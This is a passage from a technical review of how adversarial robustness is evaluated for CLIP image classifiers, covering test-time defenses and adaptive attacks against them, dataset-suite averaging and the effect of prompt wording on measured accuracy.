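Here B is the set of views, p^b the prediction for one view and p̄ the average prediction. The KL term measures how far each view's prediction is from the average. Suppose CLIP classifies the attacked original as "dog" with 99% confidence and a cropped view as "cat" with 90%. Minimizing the KL term pulls the two predictions together, which can shift the cropped view's prediction toward "dog", the wrong answer. R-TPT drops this term. It then averages the predictions for all views, giving more weight to views whose embeddings lie close to those of their neighbors. The attacked original usually lies far from the others and gets a weight near zero.

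Most of the protection comes from the averaging. In a test on a smaller CLIP model at 1/255, tuning the prompt alone gave a robust accuracy of 3.6%, plain averaging over the views gave 41.3%, and the full method gave 45.8%.

ATAC (augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction) and DBD (directional bias-guided defense) rest on almost the same idea. Both create several altered views x_i of an image and compare their embeddings with the original's:

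$$d_i = \phi(x_i) - \phi(x), \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d_i, \bar{d})$$

The shifts d_i point in different directions for a clean image but mostly the same way for an attacked one, because rotating or cropping the attacked image partly undoes the attack and moves the embedding back toward that of the original image. The score s measures how well the shifts agree in direction. It is 1 if they all point the same way and 0.45 for five equally long shifts at right angles to one another.

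*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) uses five views: a mirror image and rotations by 15 and 30 degrees each way. If s exceeds 0.85, it adds seven times the average shift to the embedding. Otherwise, it leaves the embedding unchanged. (The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would push the embedding away from the views, but this is probably a mistake.) DBD makes 31 views with random crops, JPEG compression, noise and blurring, and keeps the 16 with the most confident predictions. If s exceeds 0.8, it moves the embedding by 2.5 times the average shift. Otherwise, it moves the embedding by the average shift, which amounts to using the average of the views.

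These are the headline figures for the four defenses, all from static attacks. Accuracies are averages in percent.

| Defense | CLIP model | Attack | Datasets | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Robust, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | ViT-B/32 | PGD-10, 1/255 | 16 | 61.51 | 59.75 | 39.17 |
| TTC | ViT-B/32 | PGD-10, 4/255 | 16 | 61.51 | 55.99 | 20.63 |
| R-TPT | ViT-B/16 | PGD-100, 4/255 | 8 | 61.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 |
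| ATAC | ViT-B/32 | PGD-10, 4/255 | 13 | 62.57 | 60.20 | 80.94 |
| DBD | ViT-B/16 | PGD-100, 4/255 | 10 | 67.9 | 67.8 | 93.8 |

One dataset in the R-TPT average, Aircraft, appears not to have been attacked. Sheng and colleagues report the same accuracy on it with and without the attack for every method, including 23.9% for undefended CLIP, whereas Liu and colleagues found 0.0% for undefended CLIP under attack. Excluding Aircraft changes R-TPT's average robust accuracy only slightly, to 43.7%.

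### When attacked images are easier than clean ones

ATAC and DBD both score far higher on attacked images than on clean ones. On Country211, where the task is to name the country a photo was taken in, ATAC gets 16.45% of clean images right and 65.55% of attacked ones.

By the consistency rule, ATAC's true average robust accuracy can't exceed 60.20%, and DBD's can't exceed 67.8%. At least 20 points of ATAC's headline figure and 26 points of DBD's are therefore not real robustness, and appear only because the attack made the defended system more accurate. Sheng and colleagues themselves describe clean accuracy as the upper bound of a defense.

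An untargeted attack uses the correct label to push an image's embedding away from the correct class, so the direction of the push reveals that class. Both defenses estimate this direction and reverse it. Liu and colleagues looked separately at images that CLIP misclassified before any attack, which an attacker would have no reason to target. After the attack, DBD classified between 84.6% and 95.8% of them correctly on five datasets.

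They also reran the attack using CLIP's own prediction for the clean image in place of the true label. DBD's average accuracy on six datasets fell from about 92% to 66.8%, just below undefended CLIP's clean accuracy of 67.5%. The label leak is a discovery about adversarial images, as Liu and colleagues say, but it doesn't justify reporting 93.8% as robust accuracy.

Su and Balogh found the same leak and tested it more thoroughly. On six datasets, ATAC's robust accuracy was 81.36% at an attack budget of 4/255. When they raised the budget to 127.5/255, half the full range of brightness, the measured accuracy rose to 88.74%. A larger budget allows every change a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise. At 127.5/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray square. No classifier can then get more than about 1% right on CIFAR-100, which has 100 equally common classes,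 yet ATAC's measured accuracy there was 95.05%.

Su and Balogh ran this test to confirm their explanation, not to claim robustness at that budget. They also tried three attacks that leak less, again computing each one on undefended CLIP at the usual budget. The figures are average percent accuracies on the same six datasets.

| Static attack | Undefended CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD away from the true class | 0.03 | 81.36 |
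| The same, stopped at the first misclassification | 0.03 | 54.13 |
| PGD away from the original embedding, without labels | 10.04 | 37.51 |
| PGD toward a chosen wrong class | 0.21 | 35.44 |

The PGD attack toward a chosen wrong class is nearly as effective against undefended CLIP as standard PGD, and it more than halves ATAC's score. It uses no knowledge of ATAC, so the headline figure overstates robustness even against the weak attacker ATAC was designed for. ATAC still does well compared with undefended CLIP, and 35% would be a respectable result if the attacker really were limited to static attacks.

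### Why AutoAttack doesn't settle the matter

Su and Balogh also tested ATAC with an extended, six-part version of AutoAttack. ATAC scored 60.23% on the same six datasets at 4/255, nearly 25 points more than under the simple attack toward a chosen wrong class, so the supposedly stronger attack was much weaker.

AutoAttack runs its attacks one after another and drops an image once one of them fools the model. If that model is undefended CLIP, the first attack succeeds on nearly every image, leaving almost none for the later attacks. The results for DBD show this. Under AutoAttack, it averaged 69.8% across six datasets, with exactly the same score on each as under APGD with cross-entropy alone. Under Square alone, it scored 65.1%. Square is part of AutoAttack, so if Liu and colleagues had run both on the defended system, DBD could not have scored higher under AutoAttack than under Square.

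AutoAttack also normally skips images that the model already gets wrong. This closes off the leak for those images and probably explains why ATAC's score was so close to undefended CLIP's clean accuracy of 60.76%. ATAC was restoring CLIP's original answers, as it was built to do, but the attack was not designed to prevent this.

Liu and colleagues also changed DBD's settings for AutoAttack and the other additional attacks. They lowered the threshold for s from 0.8 to 0.6, and for FGSM, a single-step attack, they also doubled the size of the correction. A defender can't choose settings to suit an attack that hasn't happened yet. The lower threshold also exposes more clean images to the large correction, so the clean accuracy in the main results, measured with the higher threshold, doesn't apply to these settings.

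Running AutoAttack directly on the defended system would be better, though it can still fail. JPEG compression and hard thresholds produce zero or useless gradients, which weakens the three gradient-based attacks. Random views interfere with all four attacks. APGD and Square, for example, compare losses, so if the loss varies between random draws, their choices may reflect chance. An image may even count as a success because of one unlucky draw for the defense, then fail on a retest.

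### How to attack a defended system

The basic rule is to maximize the loss of the whole system, including the defense. For TTC, this means predicting how the counterattack will change the image and finding a perturbation that still causes an error afterward. Xing and colleagues give a formula for such an attack in their appendix but report no results for it. The formula approximates the counterattack with a single gradient step, because computing the full counterattack at every step of the attack would be slow.

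Some operations have no useful gradient. DBD, for example, reduces some of its views from 256 brightness levels to eight. A small change in a pixel value usually doesn't change the result, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real operation to compute the output but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Often the approximation is the identity, which treats the operation as if it had left the image unchanged.

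A yes-or-no threshold needs similar treatment. In their attack on ATAC, Su and Balogh replaced "correct the embedding if s exceeds 0.85" with a correction of variable strength:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-40\,(s - 0.85)}}$$

The attack models the correction as 12% of its full size at s = 0.80, 50% at 0.85, and 88% at 0.90. This curve is steep enough to resemble the real threshold but still has a gradient the attack can use.

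Randomness calls for averaging. Expectation over transformation (EOT) computes the gradient for several random draws and follows the mean:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_\delta\, L(g(x+\delta, r_j), y)$$

This favors changes that work for most crops or noise patterns over changes that happen to work for one.

The attacker can also target the quantity that the defense measures. If the defense changes an image only when a score s is high, the attacker can maximize L − λs, where λ sets the weight on keeping the score low. Alternatively, the attacker can let the defense change the image and try to make that correction fail.

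Researchers developed these techniques because earlier defenses kept failing. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine defenses from a single conference relied on uninformative gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more, even though their developers had generally tried to test them adaptively. The closest precedent is *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), in which Croce and colleagues studied image classifiers that adjust themselves or their input at test time. None of the defenses significantly improved the underlying model's robustness, and some reduced it. Xing and colleagues cite that study and acknowledge that adaptive attacks might get around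 TTC too.

### What adaptive attacks do to CLIP's defenses

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) is the broadest test of these defenses so far. It reports that six recent state-of-the-art methods fail under basic adaptive attacks and that their published robustness is substantially overestimated. All six measure something that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked images, then use it to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's original prediction. The paper identifies the assumption that this measurement will differ as the fundamental weakness.

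It also introduces CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), an attack aimed at the assumption. CLIP-MAD produces a wider range of adversarial images, so the expected difference no longer holds. It does not compute full gradients through the defense, and testers can combine it with existing attacks to strengthen them. In experiments on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of various test-time defenses.

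Avoiding full gradients matters in practice because they take so much compute. A 100-step attack on a defense with 64 views needs 6,400 passes through the image encoder for every image, before any averaging over random draws. This may be one reason so many developers have settled for static tests.

TTC, ATAC and DBD closely fit the description of a measurement followed by a decision. If an attack misleads TTC's measurement, so that the attacked image moves as much under noise as a clean one, TTC only adds noise. Xing and colleagues tested random noise alone as a defense, and robust accuracy was 3.86% at 1/255 and 0.06% at 4/255.

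Adaptive tests by the developers of ATAC and DBD show how far robust accuracy can drop. The TTC and ATAC rows come from Su and Balogh and average six datasets. The DBD rows come from Liu and colleagues and cover only Caltech101. The figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| Defense | CLIP model and budget | Static PGD | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 16.46 | 1.28 |
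| ATAC | ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 76.67 | 7.21 |
| DBD | ResNet-50, 1/255 | 98.7 | 50.79 |
| DBD | ViT-B/16, 4/255 | 99.4 | 1.29 |

Su and Balogh tried two strategies against each defense. Against ATAC, the "Avoid" attack is designed to fool undefended CLIP while keeping the score s low, so that ATAC does not correct the embedding. The "Lure" attack is designed to raise s, which triggers the correction, and to make the corrected embedding wrong. Avoid reduced ATAC's accuracy to 24.25%, and Lure reduced it to the 7.21% shown in the table.

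DBD fails much as ATAC does under Lure. DBD still flagged about 81% of the adaptive images at 4/255 as attacked, because their scores were above its threshold, but the estimated direction now pointed away from the true class. An attacker can therefore defeat both defenses by steering the correction, even when the measurement is right. *You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* describes another way to defeat such defenses, which is to mislead the measurement.

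The individual numbers are less certain than the overall result. The adaptive attacks on TTC and ATAC ran for only ten steps, and all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a sample of 240 images per dataset. Su and Balogh also give TTC's counterattack a budget of 2/255 in these experiments, compared with 4/255 in their main test, so the 16.46% and 1.28% figures may not describe quite the same defense. None of this could plausibly explain ATAC's fall of nearly 70 points. The figures would probably fall further if the attacks were longer, or if an image counted as robust only when it withstood both Lure and Avoid.

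DBD's 50.79% accuracy at 1/255 is the only result under an adaptive attack that shows much robustness. That attack ran for ten steps on one dataset, while the test at 4/255 used 100 steps. It is unknown whether DBD would still classify half the images correctly under a longer attack.

### The developers' replies

The main argument for static tests is that they are realistic, because anyone can download CLIP's weights but a company needn't announce which defense it runs. This is partly reasonable, since some attackers will only attack the public model.

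However, keeping the defense secret gives little protection. Sheng and colleagues worry about attacks on CLIP because most users pick from a small number of public models. Users will presumably pick their defenses from a small number of public methods too, and the code for TTC, R-TPT and DBD is public. An attacker who isn't sure which defense is running can design an image to defeat several at once.

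Static tests also make comparisons with fine-tuned models unfair. In Su and Balogh's main results, TeCoA has a robust accuracy of 8.54% and ATAC has 80.94%. But the attack on TeCoA used TeCoA's own weights, while the attack on ATAC used the weights of a system without ATAC. TeCoA would probably have scored far higher if tested only on images designed to fool the original CLIP.

ATAC's apparent lead of more than 70 points over fine-tuning disappears in a fairer comparison that uses its accuracy under an adaptive attack. ATAC kept 7.21% accuracy on six datasets under the Lure attack. On those datasets, the same paper's results average 6.8% for TeCoA and 7.6% for PMG-AFT, both under PGD-10 at 4/255.

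ATAC still has higher clean accuracy on those datasets, averaging 57.3% compared with 32.5% for TeCoA, so it would be the better system if the two were equally robust. But the comparison favors ATAC in two ways. First, the TeCoA model was fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues got much higher robust accuracy at the same budget from a larger TeCoA model trained on ImageNet. Second, ATAC's 7.21% is an upper bound from one short attack on a complicated system, and a better attack could lower it more than it could lower the result of a short PGD run on a plain model.

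Su and Balogh describe the remaining 7.21% as nontrivial robustness and add that attacking ATAC takes more computation than attacking TTC. The difference is modest, at 0.65 seconds per image instead of 0.15. An attacker with a single graphics processor could still prepare thousands of images in an hour.

Liu and colleagues also defend their method by noting that most images that defeat DBD fail against undefended CLIP, which still classifies 81.05% of them correctly. They suggest that the attack has overfitted to the defense. But an attacker facing DBD doesn't need to fool undefended CLIP as well. If the attacker is unsure whether DBD is running, the obvious approach is to maximize the loss of both systems together, which the published test doesn't try.

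They also argue that adaptive images remain detectable, because most of them still have high scores. That would be useful in a system that rejects suspicious images, but DBD classifies every image it receives. A system with rejection would need its own test, including a count of the clean images it rejects and an attack that tries to lower the score. ATAC's results under the Avoid attack suggest that causing an error while lowering the score is harder than causing an error alone, though the attack still defeated ATAC on about three quarters of the images.

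### Newer defenses with the same design

*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) appeared at about the same time as the critique and introduces MAC, a test-time defense that extends TTC by using several views of the image to guide the counterattack. The tests again use the static setting, with an attacker who has full access to CLIP's parameters and looks for a small change that makes CLIP misclassify the image. The word "adaptive" in the paper's subtitle refers to the counterattack, not to the attack. MAC improves robustness on 20 datasets, but according to the paper, the gain depends on the choice of augmentations and views, and the ones used may not suit medical or satellite images.

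*ReACT-CLIP* (August 2026) addresses a shortcoming of TTC by adjusting the strength of the correction to each image, so the defender doesn't need to know the attack budget. It reports gains of up to 46.50 points over the strongest earlier defense. But it decides whether to intervene by combining measurements of how the embedding drifts under different noise and how unstable the prediction is. CLIP-MAD is designed to manipulate such measured differences between clean and attacked images, so ReACT-CLIP's accuracy under CLIP-MAD would be far more informative than its lead over other defenses under static attacks.

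*Backdoor as Probe* (September 2026) reports how well its method detects attacked images on 16 datasets, but these results hold only for the attack that produced the images. On ImageNet, the defense has a clean accuracy of 65.9% and a robust accuracy of 60.7%. Under the same attack, undefended CLIP keeps 12.5% accuracy on STL-10. Attacks at 4/255 normally reduce its accuracy there to almost zero, which suggests that this attack used a small perturbation budget or a short search.

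Even in its own evaluation, the new defense has only a slight advantage under attack on ImageNet, where R-TPT scores 60.0%. On clean ImageNet images, R-TPT scores 71.2%, 5.3 points more than the new defense. On CIFAR-10 under attack, R-TPT scores 82.1% and the new defense 53.7%.

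## How does the choice of datasets change the average?

Papers usually compare methods by their average accuracy over a collection of datasets, called a suite. Each dataset counts equally, whether it has two classes or a thousand, and whether or not the model trained on it. When two methods are close, a single dataset can decide which has the higher average.

### The two common suites

Wang and colleagues average over 16 datasets, including TinyImageNet, on which they trained. Yu and colleagues use the same 16 to test TGA-ZSR. Schlarmann and colleagues average over 13 and report ImageNet, their training set, separately. The table below sorts the datasets into four types, following *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* by Dong, Koniusz and colleagues. The number of classes is in brackets.

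| Type | In both suites | Only in the suite of 16 | Only in FARE's suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | CIFAR-10 (10), STL-10 (10), CIFAR-100 (100), Caltech-101 (101), ImageNet (1,000; outside FARE's average) | TinyImageNet (200), Caltech-256 (256) | ImageNet-R (200), ImageNet-Sketch (1,000) |
| Fine-grained (closely related classes) | Oxford Pets (37), Aircraft (100), Flowers (102), Cars (196) | Food101 (101) | none |
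| Domain-specific | PCAM (2), EuroSAT (10), DTD textures (47) | none | none |
| Scenes | none | SUN397 (397) | none |

The two averages have only 11 datasets in common, and some of those are tested differently. Wang and colleagues enlarge every image to 224 by 224 pixels before attacking it. Schlarmann and colleagues attack CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 images at their original size, which for the CIFAR sets is 32 by 32. Their attacker can therefore adjust 3,072 values per CIFAR image, compared with 150,528 for Wang and colleagues.

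Robust accuracy depends on a dataset's classes as well as its images. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* tested TeCoA with broader categories, so that horses and zebras, for example, both counted as "equine". TeCoA's robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 37.62% to 47.20%. Confusing a horse with a zebra no longer counted as an error, so the attacker had to make the model confuse less similar things.

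### What a model that ignores the image would score

A constant predictor gives every image the same label, so no attack can change its answer. On a dataset with K equally common classes, its accuracy is 1/K at any perturbation budget. If every dataset were balanced, it would average 5.7% on the suite of 16 and 6.9% on FARE's 13. More than half of each average comes from PCAM, where it would get 50%. Undefended CLIP averages 4.90% under PGD-100 in the table by Yu and colleagues, which is lower than either average for the constant predictor.

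PCAM consists of small microscope images of lymph node tissue, and the task is to say whether they contain tumor. CLIP can barely do this even without an attack. Undefended CLIP got 52.0% right in the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues. Their figures for the fine-tuned models follow, in percent.

| Model (training budget) | PCAM, clean | PCAM, 2/255 | PCAM, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA (2/255) | 49.9 | 40.0 | 16.0 |
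| FARE (2/255) | 50.0 | 41.9 | 17.2 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 50.0 | 48.8 | 44.0 |
| FARE (4/255) | 50.0 | 50.2 | 50.2 |

The last row matches what a model would score if it always predicted the same label. It would be right on half of the whole dataset and about half of the 1,000 attacked images, and its accuracy wouldn't change when the attack budget doubled. A weak attack probably doesn't explain the result, because the same attack reduced undefended CLIP to 0.0% and the other FARE model to 17.2%. The accuracies alone don't prove that the model always gives the same answer, but counting how often it predicted each label would show whether it does.

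PCAM also inflates the benefit of training at the larger budget. FARE's average at 4/255 rises from 20.5% to 32.4% when the training budget goes from 2/255 to 4/255, but about 2.5 of those 12 points come from PCAM, where the model probably just stopped responding to the image.

PCAM puts FARE at a disadvantage in the 16-dataset suite. Yu and colleagues trained their own FARE model on TinyImageNet, and it scored 10.23% on PCAM under AutoAttack, while TeCoA scored 47.12% and PMG-AFT 48.53%. None of the three exceeded 50.01% on clean PCAM images, where guessing would score about 50%. TeCoA's average is 6.8 points higher than FARE's, and 2.3 of those points come from PCAM alone. FARE loses them because its answers still vary with the image, so an attacker can change them.

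EuroSAT is a weaker case. FARE trained at 4/255 scores 18.3% on clean images, 12.8% under attack at 2/255 and 11.1% at 4/255. The last figure is close to the roughly 10% that a model would get by predicting the same one of the ten classes for every image. But the clean accuracy is higher than that, and accuracy falls as the attack budget grows, so the model must be distinguishing some of the images. Still, undefended CLIP scores 62.6% on clean images, so the FARE model had lost most of the ability to recognize these classes before any attack.

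### PCAM and the comparison of FARE with TeCoA

Schlarmann and colleagues report that FARE leads TeCoA by an average of 32.4% to 31.9% when both are trained and tested at 4/255. Our recalculation from their published table, below, shows how much of that lead depends on PCAM.

Leaving out PCAM shrinks FARE's lead over TeCoA in average accuracy from about half a point to 0.06 points. FARE's accuracies on all 13 datasets add up to 421.9 and TeCoA's to 415.0. Without their PCAM accuracies of 50.2 and 44.0, the totals are 371.7 and 371.0, which average to 30.98% and 30.92% over the remaining 12 datasets.

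Like PCAM, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch could reasonably be left out, because they show ImageNet classes as artwork and sketches, and both models were trained on ImageNet. Here is the same calculation for several selections of datasets, in percent.

| Datasets averaged | FARE | TeCoA | FARE's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 32.45 | 31.92 | 0.53 |
| Without PCAM | 30.98 | 30.92 | 0.06 |
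| Without PCAM and EuroSAT | 32.78 | 33.13 | −0.35 |
| Without ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch | 31.85 | 30.81 | 1.05 |
| Without PCAM, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch | 30.02 | 29.49 | 0.53 |

Someone who chose the datasets after seeing the results could make either model win. Each 13-dataset average also has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, with 1,000 attacked images per dataset. Given both, it is reasonable to treat the two models as tied at 4/255.

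Although FARE's narrow win at the larger budget depends on including PCAM, the other evidence that it is the better model does not. At 2/255, FARE leads by 3.6 points with PCAM and by 3.7 without it. On clean images, it leads by 6.9 points with PCAM and by 7.5 without it.

### Training data inside the average

Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both say that TinyImageNet is not a strict zero-shot test for models trained on it, and both include it in their averages anyway. Removing one dataset from an average of n is simple:

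$$\bar{a}_{\text{without } j} = \frac{n\,\bar{a} - a_j}{n-1}$$

Here ā is the published average and a_j is the accuracy on the dataset to be removed. In the AutoAttack results of Yu and colleagues (2024), TGA-ZSR averages 30.86% and PMG-AFT 30.78%. On TinyImageNet, they score 49.45% and 44.26%. The averages for the other 15 datasets, again calculated here from the published table, are

$$\text{TGA-ZSR: } \frac{16 \times 30.86 - 49.45}{15} = 29.62 \qquad \text{PMG-AFT: } \frac{16 \times 30.78 - 44.26}{15} = 29.88$$

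TGA-ZSR's 0.08-point lead under AutoAttack becomes a 0.26-point deficit when the average excludes the dataset it trained on, so the lead came entirely from that dataset.

Large leads are much less sensitive. Under PGD-100, removing TinyImageNet cuts TGA-ZSR's lead over PMG-AFT only from 9.58 to 9.10 points.

Including the training set in the average can reduce the newest method's lead. In the PGD-10 results of Wang and colleagues, TeCoA beats their PMG-AFT on TinyImageNet, the training set, by 19.33% to 14.84%. Without that dataset, PMG-AFT's average lead over TeCoA would be about 0.6 points larger. They describe the 4.99-point improvement in their abstract as a result on 15 zero-shot datasets, but the averages behind it cover all 16.

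*Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* uses ImageNet as the training set. Removing ImageNet from the average puts FARE ahead of TeCoA under AutoAttack. Under a 20-step PGD attack, TeCoA stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from about 1.0 point to 0.2.

Models can be much more robust on the dataset they were trained on than on others. In tests by Yu and colleagues, undefended CLIP has similar clean accuracy on TinyImageNet (57.26%) and ImageNet (59.15%). After training on TinyImageNet, TGA-ZSR scores 49.45% on it under AutoAttack but only 19.28% on ImageNet, and PMG-AFT scores 44.26% and 19.17%. TinyImageNet has fewer classes and blurrier images, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a high score on the training dataset is weak evidence of robustness on datasets the model hasn't seen.

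### How zero-shot are the other datasets?

ImageNet technically counts as a zero-shot test for a model trained on TinyImageNet, even though TinyImageNet is a smaller dataset drawn from 200 of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also count as zero-shot tests for FARE and TeCoA models trained on ImageNet, although they contain only ImageNet classes.

Other datasets overlap less with ImageNet. STL-10 and CIFAR-10 contain common animals and vehicles that ImageNet also covers, and STL-10's labeled images came from the ImageNet collection. Many of the breeds in Oxford Pets are also ImageNet classes. But ImageNet has only a few general types of car and no classes for particular makes and models. It has very few flowers and nothing like PCAM's tissue images.

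To show how much this matters, the next table divides 12 of FARE's 13 datasets by their similarity to ImageNet and leaves out PCAM. The similar group is Caltech-101, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, Oxford Pets and STL-10. The dissimilar group is Cars, Aircraft, Flowers, DTD and EuroSAT. The division is rough, since CIFAR-100, for example, has some classes that ImageNet lacks. The averages are percentages for the models trained at 4/255, calculated here from Schlarmann and colleagues' table.

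| Datasets | Undefended, clean | TeCoA, clean | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, clean | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven similar to ImageNet | 84.2 | 72.3 | 46.4 | 77.0 | 45.1 |
| Five dissimilar | 61.3 | 29.7 | 9.2 | 41.2 | 11.2 |

Robust accuracy is four to five times as high on the datasets similar to ImageNet as on the dissimilar ones. TeCoA does better than FARE on the similar datasets, while FARE does better on the others. This fits their training, since only TeCoA uses ImageNet's class names, which help most when the test classes are the same or close. The overall average therefore depends on how many datasets of each kind the suite contains, and a suite with more ImageNet variants would favor TeCoA.

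Difficulty explains only part of the gap between the groups. The dissimilar datasets are harder even for undefended CLIP, and telling 196 kinds of car apart leaves little room for error because their descriptions are so alike. But undefended CLIP also does worse on clean images from ImageNet-Sketch (59.6%) than from Flowers (79.2%), and ImageNet-Sketch has about ten times as many classes. At 4/255, TeCoA nevertheless scores 34.2% on ImageNet-Sketch and only 12.4% on Flowers.

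However, sharing classes with the training data doesn't guarantee better results. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that adapting CLIP to ImageNet raised its clean accuracy there by 9.2 points, but brought little or no gain on datasets that show similar objects under different conditions, except for ImageNetV2, which imitates the way ImageNet was built. That experiment involved no attacks, so adversarial robustness may transfer differently.

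CLIP may also have seen test images during its original training. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) checked for this overlap in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's full training set, so they used YFCC100M, a public image collection that supplied part of it. They removed test images that closely resembled images in YFCC100M, as measured by one of CLIP's own image encoders, and tested CLIP again. Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on Stylized ImageNet, whose images have artificially altered textures. They conclude that overlap may explain at least part of CLIP's good performance on natural images from new sources.

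This kind of overlap could raise the clean accuracy of every model built on CLIP. It does not explain robust accuracy well, because the original training included no adversarial images and undefended CLIP scores almost zero under a strong attack. Overlap with the fine-tuning data is more concerning, because the models learn to resist attacks during fine-tuning.

### Plain averages and the alternatives

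Plain averages are easy to calculate, and researchers who use the same suite can compare their results with earlier ones. A fixed suite also prevents them from dropping datasets on which their method did badly. Dong and colleagues say that they follow the evaluation protocols of earlier work, which is a reasonable choice. When one method leads by five or ten points, a single dataset is unlikely to change the order.

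Chance-corrected scores are one alternative. They rescale each accuracy a so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

$$s = \frac{a - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

Correcting for chance changes FARE's 50.2% on PCAM to 0.4%, which fairly describes its ability on that dataset. But it also changes TeCoA's 44.0% to −12%, which doubles the gap between the two models from 6.2 to 12.4 points. Averaged over all 13 datasets at 4/255, the correction increases FARE's lead from 0.5 to 1.0 points. The formula suits clean images, where a model that can't tell the classes apart scores about 1/K. Under attack, a model can score far below 1/K because its predictions depend on the image. The correction then gives it a negative score, while a model that always predicts the same class would get about zero.

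Setting negative scores to zero removes this penalty, and TeCoA then leads FARE by 26.7% to 26.5%. Zeroing makes more sense for attacked images, because a model that does worse than always predicting the same label has shown no useful robustness on that dataset, however far below chance it falls. But it also gives the same score to a model that falls just below chance and one that gets every image wrong.

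Another option is to average within each type of dataset first. With the types used by Dong and colleagues, TeCoA leads FARE on general objects at 4/255, 45.0% to 44.1%. The two are almost level on fine-grained datasets, at 19.5% and 19.6%. FARE leads on domain-specific datasets, 26.2% to 22.3%, mainly because of PCAM and EuroSAT. These separate figures are informative, but averaging them again would give PCAM even more weight. Because it is one of only three domain-specific datasets, its weight would rise from one thirteenth to one ninth, and FARE's lead would double to 1.0 points. The grouping is also open to dispute, since Wang and colleagues put Food101 with the domain-specific datasets and give PCAM its own category.

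Tables that give a result for every dataset let readers make any of these calculations themselves. They also show differences that an average hides. Under AutoAttack, TGA-ZSR beats PMG-AFT on eight of the 15 datasets other than TinyImageNet and loses on seven. It is 3.4 points better on DTD, a dataset of textures, and 3.6 points worse on CIFAR-10.

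## How much do the results depend on the wording of the prompts?

The tester chooses the sentences placed around a dataset's class names, and those sentences are part of the classifier. Changing them can change both clean and robust accuracy, even if the image encoder's weights stay the same.

### How a template moves the boundary

If the text embeddings have length 1, CLIP prefers "cat" to "dog" for an image x whenever

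$$\phi(x)\cdot(t_{\text{cat}} - t_{\text{dog}}) > 0$$

The boundary between two classes depends only on the difference between their text embeddings. A new prompt template usually changes that difference, which rotates the boundary.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two, with each embedding given by its angle. With template A, "cat" lies at 60° and "dog" at 100°, so the boundary is halfway between them, at 80°. With template B, they lie at 64° and 108°, so the boundary is at 86°. Suppose an attack can turn any image embedding by up to 8°.

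| Image | Angle | Template A (boundary at 80°) | Template B (boundary at 86°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 75° | Correct, but the attack succeeds | Correct, and the attack fails |
| Dog | 84° | Correct, but the attack succeeds | Wrong without an attack |

Template A has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while template B has 50% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy. Both are tested with the same image encoder and an equally powerful attacker.

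### One sentence, many sentences or written descriptions

Wang and colleagues tested PMG-AFT with one fixed sentence per class, such as "This is a photo of a {}". Schlarmann and colleagues instead put each class name into a list of M templates p₁ to p_M and average the resulting embeddings:

$$\bar{t}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \psi(p_m(k))$$

The prompt list includes odd entries such as "a tattoo of the {}" and "a plastic {}". Averaging the prompts' text embeddings cancels some of what is specific to tattoos or plastic and keeps what the prompts share, which is the class. An attacker can use the same averages, so averaging isn't a defense.

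Radford and colleagues found that averaging over 80 templates raised the original CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet images by 3.5 points compared with a single template. The effect of averaging on robust accuracy is less certain, and the evidence is indirect. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* retests the published FARE and TeCoA weights, apparently with the single template "a photo of {class}". FARE's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 64.4% in that test, compared with 70.4% in the tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, but its accuracy under attack at 4/255 is almost the same, at 33.2% and 33.3%. TeCoA's clean accuracy differs by 5.9 points and its robust accuracy by 2.3. The two tests may differ in other ways, but they suggest that averaging can raise a robust model's clean accuracy considerably without making the model much harder to attack.

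A third option is to have a language model describe each class. CuPL (customized prompts via language models) produces sentences such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill". *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such descriptions to train a robust encoder with a method called SAFT, but its main results come from testing the encoder with "This is a photo of a {}". Those results therefore don't measure how robust a classifier would be if it used the descriptions as its prompts.

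### The same encoder with different prompts

Some class names need context. "Boxer" means a breed of dog in Oxford Pets but an athlete in most other text, and adding "a type of pet" to the prompt makes the meaning clear. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, tested such dataset-specific wording on a fixed TeCoA encoder, using PGD-100 at 4/255. Averaged over ten datasets, clean accuracy rose from 31.4% to 32.3%, while robust accuracy fell from 10.4% to 10.3%.

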